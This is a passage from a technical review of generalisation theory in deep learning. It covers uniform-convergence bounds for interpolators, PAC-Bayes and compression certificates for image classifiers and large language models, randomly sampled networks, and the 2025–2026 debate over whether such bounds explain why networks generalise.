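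Sutherland returned to the question in *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022), a lecture at the University of British Columbia. The lecture lists three reasons to keep uniform convergence: it covers more than one predictor, explains more about why predictors generalise, and is easier to use when the solution has no formula. The bound for interpolators has these advantages. The surrogate method of Negrea and colleagues can also recover consistency, but Koehler and colleagues object that it does not identify the small norm as the reason for it, or predict how badly other low-norm interpolators can do.

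The optimistic rate makes the dispute less important. It holds for all predictors in a fixed ball at once, whatever their training error. It therefore meets the strict definition, except that it compares the square roots of the training and population errors and bounds their difference in only one direction. Belkin was right about the ordinary gap between these errors over a norm ball, but sufficiently tight uniform bounds of this square-root form exist for Gaussian regression.

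### Beyond Gaussian regression

Later work relaxed the assumptions about labels and losses more than those about inputs. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, allowed labels to depend in any way on a few directions of the input, including through noise of varying size. They also proved that max-margin classifiers are consistent under the squared hinge loss. The inputs must still be exactly Gaussian, because the proof uses Gordon's theorem.

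*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* extends the method to several problems outside ordinary regression. One is phase retrieval, in which the learner observes the size of a linear function but not its sign. The paper also covers two-layer networks whose hidden units share weights, but not ordinary deep networks.

One way to handle non-Gaussian inputs is to show that they behave like Gaussian inputs with the same means and covariances. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) proves this for certain random features, so the known conditions for benign overfitting also apply to them. The result transfers formulas for the test error of one classifier rather than a uniform bound. Zhou, Dai and colleagues give an example where the equivalence with Gaussian data fails.

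Adamczak and colleagues prove benign overfitting directly for several kinds of non-Gaussian data by splitting the feature space into two subspaces. Uniform convergence is not enough on one of them, so there they rely instead on new versions of the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, a geometric result about when random low-dimensional sections of a high-dimensional body are nearly round.

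## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds for networks and language models

The tight bounds for Gaussian regression do not cover ordinary deep networks. For these networks, most numerical guarantees that are better than random guessing come from the weighted union bound. This bound gives each predictor its own allowance for overfitting, so it can be smaller for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels. Researchers have used it and its extension, the PAC-Bayes bound, to certify image classifiers with millions of weights and language models with billions.

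### One allowance per predictor

The weighted bound from the section on random labels gives each predictor h a weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data, and a share δP(h) of the failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of every h then exceeds its training error by at most √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.014 for a predictor of weight one half, 0.029 for a weight of one in a million, and 0.19 for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Giving each of M predictors a weight of 1/M yields the bound for a finite class. A VC or Rademacher bound has one allowance for the whole class, which must be large enough for the predictors that memorise noise. Under the weighted bound, the class can include those predictors without increasing the allowance for the others, as long as they take up little of the total weight.

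A code for predictors supplies the weights P(h), provided that no codeword is the beginning of another. If the decoder is fed fair coin tosses, it outputs any given predictor with probability 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its codeword in bits. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they are valid weights. A computer file of C bits does not mark its own end, and stating its length takes a few extra bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. Wilson describes the resulting recipe, in which one trains a network with any optimiser, measures its training error, saves it in compressed form, and puts the file size into the formula.

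LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, has about 60,000 weights, so describing it at 32 bits per weight takes 1.9 million bits. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the allowance is 3.3, which is useless. If the network is compressed to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,100 bits, the allowance falls to 0.13. The allowance reaches one half at about 0.72 bits per training example, so a useful bound for a two-class task needs a shorter description.

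### PAC-Bayes and broad regions of weights

Describing one exact setting of the weights wastes bits if many nearby settings would do as well. The PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, avoids this waste by giving a guarantee for a distribution over networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a slightly tighter version of the inequality in the section on Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

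kl(a, b) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

where P is the prior, a and b are the average training and test error of networks drawn from Q, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Leroux and colleagues note that the proof relies on a formula of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function φ of the weights, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P.

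1. Take φ to be n − 1 times the kl distance between a network's training and test error. For a fixed network, the average of exp(φ) over samples is at most n.
2. P does not depend on the sample, so averaging over P as well still gives at most n. By Markov's inequality, the average under P is at most n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Nothing in this step involves Q, so one unlucky event of probability δ covers every Q at once. The formula then bounds the average of φ under Q, and the convexity of kl gives the theorem.

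The kl distance grows when a and b differ in either direction, which is how Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier defeats such bounds.

Suppose a share V of the prior falls in a region where all networks fit the data, and let Q be the prior restricted to that region. Then KL(Q‖P) is exactly ln(1/V), so the theorem gives a smaller bound when the region of good weights is larger. For a single weight, suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is Gaussian with mean 0.5 after training. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.001, Q must have that standard deviation, and the weight contributes 6.5 to KL(Q‖P). If an accuracy of 0.5 is enough, it contributes 0.44. A weight that makes no difference to the fit can keep its prior distribution and contributes nothing, so the number of weights does not in itself increase the bound.

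### Certificates for image classifiers

John Langford and Rich Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind in the early 2000s for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the idea to networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. They trained ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then gave each weight its own Gaussian noise and ran gradient descent again, adjusting the weights and noise levels to minimise the bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights.

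| | One layer of 600 units, true labels | Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error, SGD network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Training error with noisy weights | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error with noisy weights | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound on test error with noisy weights | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

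In the first column, 5,144/55,000 is about 0.094, and the largest test error b for which kl(0.028, b) stays below this is 16.1%. Dividing 5,144 by ln 2 gives 7,400 bits, or 0.13 bits per training image. The random-label network uses 5.3 bits per image, although each label contains only 1 bit. The certificate thus passes the randomisation test, which VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail. For comparison, the best known upper bound on the VC dimension of the smallest network in the table was 26 million.

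The bound is still about five times the measured error. It is also higher for the network with five times as many weights, even though that network has the lower test error. Dziugaite and Roy conclude that they can demonstrate nontrivial generalisation but cannot entirely explain its magnitude. A bound computed from held-out images would have been about 3%.

In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used compression instead. They observed that trained networks tolerate noise injected into their layers, and used this tolerance to replace the network with one that has fewer parameters and a better bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), by Wenda Zhou and colleagues, combined compression with PAC-Bayes. Their best ImageNet network occupied 358 kilobytes and had a guaranteed error of at most 96.5%. This is better than guessing among the 1,000 classes, which is wrong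 99.9% of the time, but it guarantees correct labels for only 3.5% of new photographs. On MNIST their error bound was 46%.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, improved both figures by confining training to a random low-dimensional subspace, which makes the networks compressible. The weights are θ₀ + Pw, where a random seed generates the initial weights θ₀ and the projection P, and only the short vector w depends on the data. This reduced the MNIST description from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes and the bound to 11.55%. On ImageNet, the description shrank to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound fell only to 94.1%.

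The same work certifies an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. This looks much better, but it depends on a prior learned from part of the training data. The theorem allows this because it requires only that the prior be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. But learning the prior from data changes what the certificate explains. In the extreme case, one trains a network on half the data, centres a narrow prior P on its weights, and uses P unchanged as the posterior Q. KL(Q‖P) is then zero and the bound is very tight, but the other half of the data has served only as a test set.

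### Certificates for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that token. The weighted bound does not apply directly, because tokens in a text depend on one another and this loss has no upper limit.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) handled the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one independent example. To bound the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens. The loss then lies in an interval of length log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). For GPT-2, which has V = 50,257, setting α = 0.01 makes the interval 22 bits long and raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits.

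There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model's description has to be extremely short. The researchers combined the random subspace with LoRA, which changes each large weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. They used this combination, which they called SubLoRA, to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table gives the results in bits per token.

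| Version of the model | Certified loss | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound for SubLoRA is close to its measured loss, but SubLoRA is a poor language model that often writes ungrammatical sentences. The ordinary model's loss is 6 bits per token lower, but its bound is far worse than guessing. Among the compressed models, the bounds give the correct ranking. They also depend on structure in the text. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on how often the model's first guess is wrong became vacuous.

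With more examples, the model does not need such severe compression. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. For a fixed model, the loss on each token minus its expected value given the preceding text has mean zero, whatever that text is. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sums. The allowance has the same form as before, but n is now the number of tokens.

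With n in the trillions, rounding an existing model's weights to a few bits each, without retraining, was enough to give a non-vacuous bound. For LLaMA 2 models rounded to 2 bits per weight, the certified loss on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens was 4.28 bits for the 7-billion-weight model, 4.51 for the 13-billion and 6.39 for the 70-billion. Guessing would give a loss of 14.97 bits. People use quantised models like these in practice, so the certified models are close to useful ones.

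The bound rises with size because the allowance grows by a factor of about 3.2 when the number of weights grows tenfold. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the allowance is about 1.1 bits for the smallest of the three and 3.6 for the largest, and the larger model's training loss is not low enough to offset the increase. The bound also rose with size for the rounded GPT-2 models, from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 at 774 million.

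A comparison with Markov chains, which predict from a table of the last few tokens, shows that the certificates reflect more than word frequencies. When both models use only the previous token, the certified loss is 10.5 bits for a Markov chain and 11.1 for GPT-2. When they use the previous four, the chain's table becomes so large that its certified loss rises to 22.4 bits, while GPT-2's falls to 7.9.

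The token-level guarantee covers only the loss on next tokens drawn afresh after each context in the training data, not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these redrawn tokens well still requires generalisation, because many different tokens can plausibly follow the same context. For several GPT-2 models, an estimate of the quantity they bound also correlated strongly with accuracy on other tasks.

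Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies between tokens. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and c the number of bits per weight after rounding. The complexity is then almost exactly C = (N/D) c ln 2, and the certified loss, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), is at most the original model's training loss plus

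C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (training loss added by rounding)

where Σ measures the variation of the loss. Azuma's inequality would instead multiply the whole range of the loss by √C, which is much larger than C when C is small.

A model that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget has about one weight per 20 training tokens. For such a model with 3 bits per weight and V = 50,000, Finzi and colleagues take C to be about 1/9. The four terms are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guarantee is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing uniformly.

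They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because its rounding failed. The certified loss was lower for larger models. However, the two terms that make up most of the allowance, C ln V and √(2C), stay constant if the number of bits per weight and the ratio N/D stay constant. The improvement came from lower training loss, less variation between tokens and smaller rounding errors.

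A second estimate of complexity does fall with scale. It imagines sending the training text to a receiver who trains an identical copy of the model as the text arrives. Each token takes as many bits to send as the current model's loss on it, so the length of the whole message is the area under the training curve. The receiver ends up with both the text and the final model, so subtracting the bits needed to encode the text with the final model leaves an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed. For Pythia, this grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so the information per training token falls as models and datasets grow together. At the sizes tested, this estimate gave worse bounds than counting rounded weights, but the two estimates should cross between 20 and 30 billion weights.

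### What a certificate explains

Most of these guarantees apply to a modified network, with weights that are noisy, rounded or trained in a small subspace. We can infer little about ordinary GPT-2 from SubLoRA's certificate, because the SubLoRA model performs so differently, but a LLaMA model with carefully rounded weights behaves much like the original. The "disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds that Leroux and colleagues describe come closer to covering the ordinary network, because they hold for a single network drawn from Q instead of the average over Q, although that network is still noisy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports guarantees for trained networks as they are. Lei and Xie's 2026 bound also covers unmodified networks, but only those with one hidden layer.

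The language-model certificates also address an easier question than how an image classifier with 33 weights per training image can generalise. A language model with one weight per 20 tokens is not overparameterised in that sense. At 4 bits per weight, its description takes 0.2 bits per token, so counting the rounded weights is nearly enough for a certificate, without showing that trained networks are unusually simple. Such a model is also typically trained on each token about once, so its loss on a token before training on it is already a valid estimate of test loss.

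Even a tight bound may not explain why a network performs well. A short description and a low training error together guarantee a low test error, but the bound does not explain why training finds networks that both fit the data and compress well. Finzi and colleagues admit that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Their estimate depends on the shape of the training curve, which they take as given.

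Larger networks usually predict better, so the effect of model size is a useful test of these bounds. The results are mixed, although Wilson says that recent bounds become tighter with larger models. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds rise with size, as do the token-level bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. The bounds for Pythia fall, but each larger model had more data. With SubLoRA and a fixed dataset, the certified loss was 12.12 bits at 124 million weights, 11.95 at 458 million and 12.01 at 849 million, while the bound on wrong first guesses rose from 96.4% to 96.5%. Lotfi and colleagues had tuned the smallest model most carefully, so the larger ones might have done better with equal effort. Even so, a difference of about 1% in the bound is weak support for the claim that larger models find simpler descriptions. Whether larger models seem simpler also depends heavily on the compression method.

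### Networks drawn at random

If broad regions of good weights explain generalisation, gradient descent might not be essential, and any method that picks a typical network among those that fit the data should do well. One such method draws weights from the prior P until a network fits all n training examples. PAC-Bayes gives this method a guarantee directly, because Q is P restricted to the networks that fit, and KL(Q‖P) is log(1/V), where V is the probability that a network drawn from P fits.

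With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the average test error of such networks is at most 2.3% if one in a million random networks fits the data. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ does, the bound is 21%. When the labels are coin tosses, the share of random networks that fit them averages 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of 50.5%, just above the 50% error of guessing. The guarantee therefore depends on random networks being far more likely to match real labels than random labels.

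Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried this guess-and-check method in a paper first posted in 2022. According to Wilson, their randomly drawn networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD. He also cites experiments by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, in which gradient descent on the full training set nearly matched SGD for large networks. He concludes that generalisation does not require the biases of stochastic optimisation, because among settings that fit the data, those that generalise far outnumber those that don't. Relatedly, the post *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* argues that SGD approximately samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the distribution of random networks would also describe what SGD finds.

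Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that random interpolating networks with rounded weights typically generalise if a narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels. Suppose each weight can take 16 values, and a network agrees with the teacher if 1,000 particular weights are set correctly, whatever the others are. Then at least 16⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all settings fit any sample with the teacher's labels, so ln(1/V) is at most 2,773. By the bound above, about 26,000 examples bring the average test error down to 10%, even if the network has a billion other weights.

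Guess-and-check is feasible only for very small samples, since a success rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would never produce a network. Width may also affect guess-and-check and SGD differently. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared random and SGD-trained networks with zero training error, also on small samples. Widening the networks improved generalisation under SGD but not under random sampling, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Making the networks deeper harmed generalisation to a similar degree in both cases, which they attributed to the architecture. These findings count against Wilson's suggestion that larger networks generalise better because good solutions take up more of their weight space.

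In least-squares regression, a typical exact fit can be much worse than the one gradient descent finds. The isotropic example with twice as many features as examples, a signal strength of 5 and a noise variance of 1 shows this. Suppose weight vectors are drawn from a Gaussian prior with an average squared length of 5, and only those that fit the data exactly are kept. Their average is the minimum-norm fit, which is the one gradient descent finds, but each also has a random component in the directions that the data leaves free. This component adds 5 × (1 − 1/2) = 2.5 to the excess risk, raising it from 3.5 to 6.0, which is worse than the 5 from always predicting zero.

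The experiments show that neural networks can generalise on small tasks without SGD's particular bias. They leave open whether that bias affects generalisation on large tasks, where nobody can draw a comparison sample.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds already explain benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models. He uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference for simple predictors within a flexible class, and illustrates it with degree-15 polynomials whose penalty increases with the power of x. On three regression problems of differing complexity, these polynomials matched or beat both quadratics and unpenalised degree-15 polynomials at every sample size. The extra flexibility did no harm because the penalty let the curve become complicated only when needed to fit the data. Wilson adds that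 compressed size is the "precise formal measure" of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues said was missing for large networks.

He calls it an open question why larger models appear to be biased towards more compressible solutions. He also treats representation learning, the way networks form their own features, as a distinctive property of deep learning that these bounds do not explain. His argument is strongest against the claim that good generalisation by a very flexible model contradicts learning theory. It is weaker as an account of particular networks, because the available bounds for them are either loose or use a prior that depends on the data.

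LawrenceC's essays from April 2026 reach the opposite verdict, partly because they set a different standard. LawrenceC wants a theory that uses generalisation bounds to explain how networks trained by SGD behave in practice. By that standard, the random-label experiments and the norm bounds that grow with the sample were severe failures, and LawrenceC finds that nobody has since supplied the explanation. Wilson can accept most of this evidence, since it concerns bounds that he also rejects. They still disagree about whether a certificate for a compressed network explains the original network.

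Some theorists no longer seek guarantees. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe training in the way physics describes motion. It would make quantitative predictions, which experiments could refute, about aggregate quantities such as the loss over time or statistics of the final weights. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they cite simplified models with exact solutions, limits such as very wide networks, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings and behaviour shared across systems. The theory would address why training produces the networks it does, which the certificates leave open. But a law for the average loss of a family of networks gives no guarantee for a particular network.

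*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, May 2026) gives a more specific account of how training affects test predictions. Litman and Guo track the vector of a network's outputs on all the training examples. At each moment, the network's current tangent kernel determines the directions in which training can move this vector. They call the directions in which training reduced the loss the "signal channel" and the remaining directions the "reservoir". They prove that error left in the reservoir has no effect on predictions at any new input. For the squared loss, they also prove that a fixed linear map, determined by the path of training, converts the change in training outputs into the change in test outputs, even if the kernel changes substantially. In their experiment, the kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the map's predictions had a correlation of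 0.991 with the true changes.

The reservoir cannot by itself explain why fitting noise is harmless, because it contains only error that training has not removed. Once a network with squared loss fits every noisy label exactly, the reservoir contains no error. Litman and Guo use a second argument for noise in the signal channel. The part of the gradient that all examples share pushes in a consistent direction, so its effect grows in proportion to training time T. The random part from individual batches partly cancels, so its effect grows only like √T. Label noise also contributes a term of order T/√n, which is small compared with the signal when n is large. The proof of the T/√n rate assumes that replacing training examples changes the relevant gradients only a little, and whether large networks satisfy this stability assumption is an empirical question.

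The theory does lead to a practical rule for the Adam optimiser, which is to update a weight only when its average gradient over a batch is larger in magnitude than that average's standard error. For a batch of size b, this means that the squared average exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1. Litman and Guo report that the rule made networks move from memorising to generalising five times sooner in one standard setting, and improved the fine-tuning of language models on noisy human preferences.
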